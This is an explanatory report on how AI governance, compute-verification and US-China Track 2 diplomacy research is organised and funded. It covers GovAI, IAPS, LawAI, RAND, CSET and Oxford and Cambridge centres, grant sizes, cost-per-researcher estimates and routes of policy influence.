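# Who does and who funds research on AI governance, verification and Track 2 diplomacy

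## What are AI governance, verification and Track 2 diplomacy, and why does research on them need outside money?

AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the research on them. Two smaller kinds of work belong with it. Verification researchers look for ways for one party to an agreement to check that another is complying. Track 2 diplomacy brings together people from rival countries who hold no government office. Much of this work happens in think tanks, university groups and non-profit organisations that have little to sell and depend largely on grants.

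### The three kinds of work

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines AI governance broadly, to include both the study and the practice of norms, policies, laws and institutions, including ones that do not exist yet but should. In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe distinguished the field from technical AI safety on the grounds that safety researchers work on how to build AI, while governance researchers work on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

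A typical product of AI governance research is a draft rule for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice spells out how a company could meet them. Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the Code, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). He directs policy and research at GovAI, a London research organisation that dates from about 2016, and is not an official.

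Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. One product of this research is a method that Shavit (2023) designed, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, for checking rules on training compute, the processing power used to make a model. Under this method, firmware on each specialised AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions. An inspector reads the snapshots from a random sample of chips and works with the owner to confirm that the training recorded in the transcript would have produced them. The countries that make the chips track each one so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

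Sampling keeps the burden of inspection tolerable. If 1% of chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Shavit presented the method as an outline with open problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market in 2023, and many lacked the security features the method needs.

Diplomats number their talks by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses Track 1 for official meetings between governments. In Track 1.5, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 meetings include no serving officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two" in 1981, though people were already holding such meetings.

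The United States and China have discussed AI on every track. They held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained of American restrictions. On 25 August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met with the Asia Society, an American non-profit, for a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026) lists AI among the topics.

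The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) gives an unusually clear picture of Track 2 diplomacy, since many such meetings publish nothing. The committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund met in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025 for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record about semiconductors, AI and mobile networks, then published a text with joint recommendations.

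Unofficial talks are useful because governments can disown them. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former official, takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run for seven years. He said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about what comes out of such a process.

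### An example: a limit on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China are considering a limit on the size of training runs. Governance researchers would propose the rule, probably as a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP per second). For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The drafters also have to decide whether a training run above the threshold would require a report to a regulator, require a safety test, or be banned.

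Verification researchers study how others could tell whether such rules are being followed. A chip owner could report one forbidden training run as several small ones, and, as Shavit points out, permitted and forbidden training use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to show that a group of chips wasn't used for a large forbidden run. The owner can show that the chips are incapable of one, for instance because they sit in small pods with slow outside connections, or can account for enough of the chips' working hours that too few remain for such a run.

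Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose hardware in the data centres and another data centre that both sides have checked and that can run tests without exposing secrets.

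Neither group of researchers can determine through desk research whether Washington or Beijing would accept the inspectors. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, discusses Plan A, a proposal under which the two countries would declare their compute and pause training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that Beijing would welcome it. China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and it hesitates to offer the openness that arms control requires.

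If Kimmel is right, better monitoring will not be enough, because it addresses the fear that the other side will cheat but not the fear that an agreement both sides kept would lock China into second place. A closed meeting of experts is an inexpensive way to find out which fear weighs more. If a Chinese participant objects to foreigners reading model weights, verification researchers know they need a method that avoids this, but an objection to the threshold itself is one for the people who drafted it to reconsider.

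Participants can have this conversation without disclosing much sensitive information. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that such dialogues could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what a country's systems can do. It lists "red lines" and possible international agreements among the safer subjects.

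The last step, in which an idea moves from unofficial to official talks, has a precedent. China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, recalled in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials used Track 2 dialogues to float options for resuming the talks, then negotiated formally. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart them. This is one insider's recollection, and reopening a suspended channel is a much smaller thing than limiting AI training.

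### Why markets supply little of this work

If the limit in the example prevented a disaster, everybody would benefit, including people and states that had paid nothing towards it. Economists call this a public good, and private buyers tend to pay for too little of it. Similarly, Dafoe described the extreme risks of AI as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, across borders and generations, and he thought markets were less likely to deal with them.

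Governments are the main users of this work, and they need the help. Edelman said that officials do not have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outside experts for them. Ben Garfinkel, who runs GovAI, describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce". But an official who wants a study may not have a budget for it. A ministry has little reason to pay for treaty verification when it has no AI treaty to enforce, and the treaty may never come about unless somebody has already shown that verification works. Governments also have a reason to avoid funding Track 2 meetings, since visibly paying for one makes it harder to disown what the participants say there.

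Companies pay for governance research that serves their own products. A developer has to know how to comply with the law in California or the EU. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from AI companies writing safety and security policies. Research on methods that would let a foreign government inspect a company's data centres is much harder to justify to shareholders.

Some parts of a verification system do have commercial backers. Chip makers already build in some of the security features that verification could use, because customers want them for cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues add that American firms could earn more abroad if checks on how buyers use chips replaced export bans on whole countries. They suggest that AI security institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), philanthropists and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) could support the rest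 of the research and development.

### Who does the work, and what kinds of money pay for it

Independent think tanks, such as GovAI and Brookings, are non-profits that choose their own subjects and write mainly for policymakers. University centres, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and Trager's report appeared, do similar research. Government institutes answer to ministers. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, tests frontier AI, which means the most capable current general-purpose models. Company policy teams work on regulation and safety rules for their employer.

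Organisations and people move between these categories. GovAI was part of the University of Oxford in 2018 and counts 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. People who took part in its programmes in 2025 went on to the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

Money comes in four main forms. A philanthropic grant is a gift from a foundation or a wealthy donor, either for one project or for the organisation to spend as it chooses. Public research grants come from state funding bodies, usually after other academics have reviewed the proposal. A government budget is the sum a state gives its own institute each year. Company money comes either as a gift, which in principle leaves the recipient free to decide how to use it, or as a contract for a specific piece of work. None of these forms is limited to one kind of organisation. University centres take philanthropic grants,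 and think tanks can take government contracts.

### From a handful of researchers to a field

Dafoe called scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible" in his August 2018 research agenda. His own centre, one of the first dedicated groups, had five full-time researchers, according to GovAI (2018). *Foundations for the Future* (2021) still found few specialist government institutions for AI governance anywhere. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in about 2019. Its results include parallel glossaries of AI terms and, Brookings reports, agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions.

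The field grew after 2023, the year Britain held the first large intergovernmental meeting on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park, and announced what is now the AI Security Institute. Shavit's paper also dates from 2023. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still describes AI verification as a research agenda that had "recently emerged". Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025.

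Track 2 dialogues multiplied while the American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI, Kimmel writes, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 between China and the West. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts also held a closed meeting in Thailand, and two participants asked DefenseScoop (2024) to publish nothing until it was over. The two governments then went more than two years without official AI talks, Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had now established an official dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

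### How to read the figures

Numbers about this field are easy to misuse. In 2018 the Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and GovAI mentioned the award in its annual report. The money went to the whole institute, of which GovAI was one part, and a grant of that size normally covers several years, though GovAI did not say how many. Dividing the award by GovAI's five researchers, which gives £2.7 million each, would therefore overstate what a researcher costs.

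A pledge is weaker than a grant, because the donor can still delay it, attach conditions or withdraw it. GovAI thanks its funders for their 2025 "commitments and donations" without separating the two, so readers can't tell from its donor list how much cash it received that year. Expenses are a more reliable measure of an organisation's size. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, though that includes the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office.

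Headcounts can also mislead. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff "across both permanent and visiting positions", and some of the visitors stay for only a year. Its research team grew a little over threefold, from five in 2018 to 17. Comparing those five researchers with all 40 staff would wrongly suggest eightfold growth. Dividing the year's spending by 40 would overstate spending per staff member, because the $11.9 million also paid for the three-month fellows. The report puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74 on one page and 81 on another.

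Johnny Walsh of USIP observes that gatherings that have always taken place, such as academic exchanges, are now often called Track 2, so part of any increase in the number of Track 2 dialogues may be due to relabeling.

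## Which think tanks work on AI governance, and what does their money buy?

GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) work almost entirely on advanced AI. Larger institutes such as RAND and Brookings have added AI to older programmes on security or public policy. Others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, study how AI already affects workers and citizens. GovAI and LawAI, which both break down their spending, spend most of their money on people, who produce anything from risk estimates to model legislation.

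### The specialists in advanced AI

GovAI lists 28 publications for 2025, many with outside co-authors. One, by Luca Righetti, shows how this research can be useful to a regulator. Several AI companies test whether their models could help somebody make a biological weapon, but the test scores don't measure how much risk that help would create. Righetti built a simple risk model to estimate this. He assumed that AI systems raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rose from 0.15% to 1.0%.

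Righetti estimated the additional harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this sort would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and reached similar medians, though all the forecasts were very uncertain. Readers who find the result alarmist can at least identify which input they think is wrong.

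GovAI also studies narrower questions. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found the totals about equal. She called her estimates provisional because the Emirates did not yet have a data centre of that size. If she is right, American companies are building there for some other reason, such as subsidies or a hedge against delays at home. In another project, researchers asked experts and forecasters how better AI models would change the risk of an epidemic, and found that models had already reached levels of ability that the experts had not expected until after 2030.

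IAPS writes mainly for Washington. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists eight major reports. IAPS researchers collected evidence that smugglers bring large numbers of AI chips into China, and proposed "differential access", a way of steering access to AI systems with hacking skills towards people who defend computer networks. They also studied how the China AI Safety and Development Association copes with pressures at home and abroad.

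LawAI employs lawyers. According to its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project and studied pandemics and institutional design before narrowing its work to AI. One team works on American law, another on EU law, and a third on ideas that no legislature has taken up yet. The third team's main idea is "law-following AI", the proposal that developers should build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) to refuse illegal actions.

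In December 2025 LawAI extended the idea to treaties. If a state's AI agents refused to breach a treaty, other states might have more reason to trust it to comply. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes this as a possible "commitment mechanism" that still faces legal, technical and political hurdles. One hurdle, familiar from arms control, is that other states would need some way to check that the agents were built to refuse.

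### Larger institutes and other traditions

RAND is an American research organisation that has long worked for the armed forces. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology studies how much computing power frontier AI needs, how developers can protect their models from theft, and how AI changes the risk of biological weapons. The centre's listed subjects also include mirror life, a potential form of life, built from mirror-image molecules, that could endanger people, animals and plants. The centre and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, run a project called Canary on risk evaluation and biosecurity.

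Much of the AI centre's research is work that RAND starts itself and donors support. By contrast, American federal agencies supplied 71% of RAND's total revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Contributions and foundations supplied about 19%, and companies less than 1%. RAND doesn't publish the centre's share of the total. It names Longview, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving among its donors but doesn't say whether their gifts were for AI work.

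Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, gave RAND $6 million in August 2024 for one of the two centres from which the present one grew, according to its grant record *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a second gift, of $2.5 million in May 2025, which went partly to a training programme in technology policy and a new centre for China studies. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend both gifts.

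The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University in Washington, studies the security implications of new technologies, with a focus on AI. In the early 2020s, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had added $42 million to its grant, bringing total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. At that point it had over 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a page for donors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also in Washington, treats AI as a matter of defence and competition with China.

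Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are general institutes, where AI competes with subjects such as trade, health or nuclear weapons. Their scholars bring contacts and experience from those fields, which Brookings draws on in its dialogue with Tsinghua University. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a younger general institute, reports that its revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to around $20 million in 2025, with a little over 30 full-time staff. Revenue can include money meant for later years, so these figures don't show how much FAI spent.

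The AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute focus instead on surveillance, the power of large technology companies, and decisions that software makes about people's work or benefits. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) works in the same tradition. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* records a grant to DAIR of $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, or about $0.7 million a year. IAPS received roughly eight times as much a year from its largest known grant. Each figure covers only one grant, and both institutes may have other income, so the ratio doesn't show how funding for the two traditions compares.

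Concordia AI, in Beijing, explains Chinese work on AI safety to foreigners and foreign work to Chinese readers, and takes part in dialogues between the two sides. It can ask members of the Chinese AI Safety and Development Association about the association, which a think tank in London would have to study from published documents.

### What they disclose

| Organisation | Staff | Money | Funders |
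|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 40 full-time, end of 2025 | $11.9 million spent in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, small donors |
| LawAI | 28, end of 2025 | $5.1 million spent in 2025 | Unnamed foundations and individuals |
| IAPS | 10 hired in 2025; no total in its annual review | No budget in its annual review | Unnamed philanthropic organisations and individuals |
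| RAND, all subjects | No separate figure for the AI centre | $469.7 million revenue, fiscal 2025 | More than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors |
| CSET | More than 50 in the early 2020s | More than $100 million for 2019–2025 | Mainly Open Philanthropy; also the Hewlett Foundation |

IAPS is unusual here because its main funder is easy to identify, but only from other sources. IAPS names no donor in its *Governance*, though it promises to take nothing from for-profit organisations. Its fiscal sponsor is Rethink Priorities, another think tank, so IAPS has no separate board and uses Rethink Priorities' operations staff. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a grant to IAPS of $11,510,081 over two years, awarded in April 2025. That averages $5.8 million a year, a little more than LawAI spends. An earlier grant was $2.9 million, according to Open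 Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy & Strategy — General Support*.

LawAI's donors are harder to identify. Open Philanthropy once gave $75,000 for LawAI's summer fellowship, when LawAI had a different name. *Legal Priorities Inc*, a compilation of American tax filings by the software company Grantable, lists $5.5 million in grants to LawAI's legal entity between 2021 and 2024. Of that, $5.0 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on money at the suggestion of other donors. Coefficient Giving uses the trust to support RAND, but that doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving funded the grants to LawAI.

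Think tanks could disclose much more about their funding without much trouble. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the donor, month and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more. Epoch's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025, so readers can see how much Epoch depends on one funder.

GovAI names its large donors but not the amounts they gave. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists four grants between November 2024 and February 2025 that total $4.4 million, the largest being $3.0 million for general support. That total isn't enough to work out what share of GovAI's 2025 budget Open Philanthropy paid for.

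### What GovAI bought with $11.9 million

GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, from about $6 million the year before. It spent about 60% of the 2025 total, or $7.1 million, on staff, about 20% on premises and equipment, and the rest on contractors, events, travel and other operations. Full-time staff rose from around 30 to 40, and the research team grew from 11 to 17.

Dividing $11.9 million by the average number of staff during the year, about 35, gives $340,000 per employee. Dividing it by the 17 researchers gives $700,000 per researcher, but neither figure is a reliable measure of what a researcher costs.

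The three-month fellows distort the figures most, because GovAI counts their pay as a staff cost but leaves them out of its headcount. If there were 81 fellows, the higher of GovAI's two figures, they worked about 20 full-time years in total, so the money paid for roughly 55 years of work rather than 35. GovAI doesn't say how much the London fit-out cost, so the table below excludes all premises costs, which removes too much.

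| Spending counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, $11.9 million | 35 full-time staff | $340,000 |
| Everything, $11.9 million | 55 years of work, with fellows | $215,000 |
| Everything except premises, $9.5 million | 55 years of work, with fellows | $170,000 |
| Staff costs only, $7.1 million | 55 years of work, with fellows | $130,000 |

The last figure is probably too low for a permanent researcher, because fellows are likely to earn less than senior staff. LawAI's staff costs are a useful check because they exclude its seasonal fellows, who are counted under other expenses. They were 71% of its $5.1 million spending, or $3.6 million, for an average of 24 people. That is about $150,000 each for pay, taxes and benefits, or $210,000 with all other spending included. One more researcher at a think tank of this kind should therefore cost a donor much closer to $200,000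 a year than to $340,000.

GovAI spent some of its money in 2025 on preparing to grow. It hired recruiters, assistants, an office manager and a general counsel, and expects the larger operations team to support up to 30 additional staff over the coming years. If it grows as planned, its cost per researcher should fall, but it will have an expensive office in central London and more operations staff than it needs if funders lose interest.

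These sums are small for the AI industry, but not for the governments GovAI advises. LawAI puts the yearly budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute, at roughly $10 million. If that figure is right, a non-profit with 40 staff spent more than the federal body that tests frontier models.

### How research reaches a decision

Officials seldom adopt a paper directly and more often bring in the person who wrote it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented recent example.

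The drafters had to turn a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks into procedures that engineers could follow, and few people knew both the law and the models. Anderljung of GovAI was one of the vice-chairs. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the law behind the Safety and Security chapter. The Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it voluntarily.

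A small number of people have helped to write the EU's AI rules, interpret them and staff the office that will enforce them. GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's research service, and its risk management team plans to study how companies can comply with new legal requirements, including the EU's. LawAI is writing a legal commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models with the University of Cambridge and a dozen outside contributors. Two of LawAI's former research scholars started jobs at the AI Office in 2025, and two more had accepted offers for 2026.

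Secondments, in which a think tank lends staff to a government, are less visible. GovAI has lent staff to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where two supported its Strategic Foresight Unit. Anderljung also spent time at the UK Cabinet Office. The host gets expertise it might not be able to hire, and the researcher learns which questions officials need answered and by when.

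Testimony is more public and probably weaker. It puts an idea on the record, but legislators hear many ideas and can ignore them. In July 2025, Winter told a European Parliament committee that the law should require AI systems to follow the law, and that the AI Office needed more capacity.

People also spread ideas when they change jobs. Matheny worked at IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, then at CSET and in the White House before he ran RAND. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* cites this record as a reason for an earlier gift of $2.5 million for him to spend as he saw fit. Former GovAI staff and fellows have gone to the US Senate and Anthropic, among other places. GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies, but in 2025 its researchers also objected to policies that let a developer relax its precautions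 when a competitor releases a riskier model.

### How much of this influence is real?

GovAI and LawAI each describe their own role in the Code in enough detail to check. Each names a person, a task and a document, and the Commission or another drafter could easily contradict a false claim. But Anderljung and Winter shared the drafting with others, and neither organisation attributes a particular clause to itself. To know what either person changed, one would have to compare successive drafts, find out who asked for each revision, and guess what the Code would have looked like with someone else in the job.

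Claims of influence based on similarities between a paper and a bill are weaker. IAPS says that the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, incorporated its research on location verification, or checking that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. It makes a similar claim about a second bill, Stop Stealing Our Chips, and its proposal to reward or protect whistleblowers who report export violations. Anyone can compare the texts, but even a close match would not show whose work the drafters had read, because Shavit had already proposed tracking AI chips in 2023.

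In June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. LawAI argued that the proposal raised serious problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what a budget bill may contain, and briefed congressional staff. The Senate removed the moratorium at the start of July. Many others had opposed it for reasons unrelated to the Byrd Rule, and LawAI claims only that it became a "go-to advisor" in the debate. That claim is plausible, and having such an advisor would be useful even if no vote depended on it.

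Only the people who made the decisions can provide the evidence to settle such questions. Sarah Beran, for example, recalls that American officials used Track 2 dialogues to try out options. There is much less evidence of this kind for think-tank papers, and officials have little reason to disclose that an outsider wrote part of their text. Think tanks have good reason to publicize their influence, because their donors read the annual reports. Press coverage, downloads and briefings are easier to count than changed decisions, so the reports cite them often. IAPS mentions more than 40 media features, which suggests that journalists find its staff useful.

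### Where the subjects cluster

The specialist think tanks work on many of the same subjects. GovAI, IAPS and LawAI all worked on AI agents in 2025, and seven of GovAI's 28 publications have the word "agent" in their titles. About as many of GovAI's publications deal with oversight of AI companies, such as how an outside reviewer could tell whether a developer is following its own safety policy. All three think tanks and RAND also work on compute. GovAI forecast how many models would pass various compute thresholds by 2028, LawAI has a programme on compute and the law, IAPS studies chip smuggling and RAND estimates how much compute frontier AI requires. GovAI and RAND also study biological weapons.

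Some of this work is collaborative, which makes the field look larger than it is. IAPS and LawAI each take credit for what appears to be the same 2025 report, which proposes bringing technical experts into the American government during an AI emergency. Two people from IAPS contributed to the Oxford study of verification by Harack and colleagues. The organizations are also linked through their boards. GovAI's board includes Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, and Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, who directs that initiative, sits on LawAI's board with Jonas Freund, who leads risk management research at GovAI. These ties can help the organizations avoid duplicating work, but their researchers may also share blind spots.

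International agreements get much less attention. GovAI lists international cooperation and US-China relations among its areas of expertise on its Every.org donation page, and in September 2025 it held a closed discussion on whether Britain could mediate between the two countries. But judging by their titles, none of its 28 publications that year was about checking whether a state complies with an AI agreement, and only one, on sharing the benefits of AI between countries, was directly about international arrangements. RAND's AI centre does not list verification as a research area, although its work on compute could contribute to it. LawAI's speculative article on treaties is an exception.

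One likely reason is that companies and regulators need advice on domestic rules now, while no AI treaty is in force. GovAI's plans for 2026 follow this demand and do not list verification of international agreements. It expects its research team to grow by 25–50% and wants to take on society's resilience to AI, states' use of AI, the automation of AI research and AI's effect on economic growth.

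## How do university researchers pay for this work?

University researchers depend mostly on fixed-term grants. Foundations pay for many of the people who work on advanced AI, while universities provide buildings, students and professors' salaries. Public research councils also fund AI research, but British councils have recently favoured engineers, and the largest American source of public funding for social scientists is closing.

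### Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere

Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote their study of verification at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which is part of the Oxford Martin School. Trager, who studies international relations, leads the initiative with Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist. The school's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) claims that people affiliated with the initiative hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the British AI institute, but doesn't name them.

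The initiative's largest known grant is £4,251,555 over four years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. It pays for postgraduate students, visiting faculty and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) who do technical analysis useful to governance. The grant comes to about $1.4 million a year, a quarter of what IAPS gets from its main grant.

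Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity includes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and teaches master's and doctoral students. The two centres jointly run the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh leads. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI*, the programme studies which developments in AI could have extreme or lasting effects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $280,000 in 2024, according to *General support of AI* on Longterm Wiki, a third-party database.

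The Leverhulme Centre began with an unusually long grant. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave it £10 million, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced that the grant would support the centre for ten years. The grant averages £1 million a year for a centre with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and more than ten years have passed since it was announced.

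Also at Cambridge, Verity Harding directs the AI & Geopolitics Project, which disputes the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)* names no funder. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding examined 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, using ChatGPT to help sort them into themes. They concluded that countries could start cooperating now in areas such as farming, healthcare and cybersecurity. The study is weak evidence about what the United States and China would accept, because half of the documents came from the OECD, which China has not joined, and none came directly from either government.

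Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, founded in 2019, covers a much wider range of subjects and publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. Tsinghua University in Beijing has an Institute for AI International Governance, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, as well as the centre that holds the dialogue with Brookings. The Chinese groups' funding is harder to trace from abroad. Many researchers work across institutions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* lists affiliates from RAND, the University of Toronto and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

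### From a question to a publication

A law lecturer at a British university who wants to study the legal powers a foreign inspector would need to enter an American data centre already has a salary. The lecturer still needs money for an assistant, travel and time away from teaching.

A lecturer seeking a grant would have to narrow the research question to fit a funder's call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited proposals on AI governance from anywhere in the world until 25 January 2026, but excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. A study of treaty inspections would probably have qualified, but a study of software in welfare offices probably would not. *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), from Schmidt Sciences, another private funder, rules out research that focuses on advocating a specific policy or law. Under that agenda,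 the lecturer could analyse treaty inspectors' powers only as part of a scientific project, and could not make a draft statute the goal.

Public councils usually send a proposal to other academics for review and then have a panel rank it, which takes months. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's research councils, moved much faster with its *Fundamental AI Research Lab* call. Universities had to register by 16 March 2026 for a grant due to start on 1 May. UKRI did this by postponing most of the decision. The first research grant lasts 18 months, and about six months in, the winner has to submit a full proposal for five more years of funding.

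The next expense is overheads, the costs of running the university that no single project causes, such as payroll and heating. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits them to 10% of a university project's direct costs, so a project with $1 million of direct costs can receive at most $100,000 for overheads. If the university's real overheads are 40%, it has to find the other $300,000 itself. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* sets the same limit. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving typically allows 15% for organisations other than universities, which gives think tanks a small advantage.

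British research councils also pay less than the full cost of research. In the AI lab call, UKRI pays 80%, so a £7.5 million project brings in £6 million. A head of department might reasonably see a large grant as an expense, because the other £1.5 million has to come from elsewhere. Funders like such limits because more of their money reaches researchers.

The lecturer can then hire a postdoc, but usually only for as long as the grant lasts. The AI lab call funds doctoral students for four years, but the postdocs who help train them have guaranteed funding for only 18 months.

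Publication adds another delay because law and political science journals commonly take a year or more to review and print an article. Researchers avoid this delay by releasing reports and drafts first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists 22 publications since July 2023, 11 of them from 2025. One compared AI companies' practices with the EU's Code of Practice and came out the same month the Commission published the final Code.

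| Event or commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| Senate debate on the moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Weeks |
| Drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, 2024–2025 | About ten months |
| First research grant for a British AI lab | 18 months |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to the Oxford initiative | Four years |
| Doctoral studentship at a British AI lab | Four years |

A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 would finish in 2030, a year after Plan A's proposed deadline for the United States and China to pause training. Academic projects are therefore a poor way to answer a legislator's question about a pending bill, but they suit questions that will still matter in five years, such as why states have cheated on past arms treaties.

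### What public research councils offer

Britain has the most visible programme. On 23 June 2026 the government announced up to £60 million over six years for two AI labs, one under University College London and one under Oxford, as part of a £1.6 billion UKRI strategy. According to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, the original plan was for one £40 million lab, so each lab will get less on average than the single lab would have. The London lab, SOFAIR, will design open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware. The Oxford lab, BOLD, will look for more efficient ways for AI to learn. Neither is a governance centre, although a better understanding of how AI works could help with safety.

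Lawyers and social scientists have had access to smaller sums. An older UKRI call, *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, offered £3.5 million over three years for a programme run with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Applicants needed experience of working across the humanities, social science and technical subjects. The programme became BRAID, and Research Connect's *UKRI Investing £100m in Transformative Innovations in AI Research* reports that a second phase with £7.6 million extends it to 2027 and 2028. That is about an eighth of the award for the two technical labs. Another scheme, Responsible AI UK, accepted researchers from all disciplines for projects of up to four years, but UKRI required them to start by May 2024. Much of the work funded as responsible AI has little to do with frontier AI or treaties.

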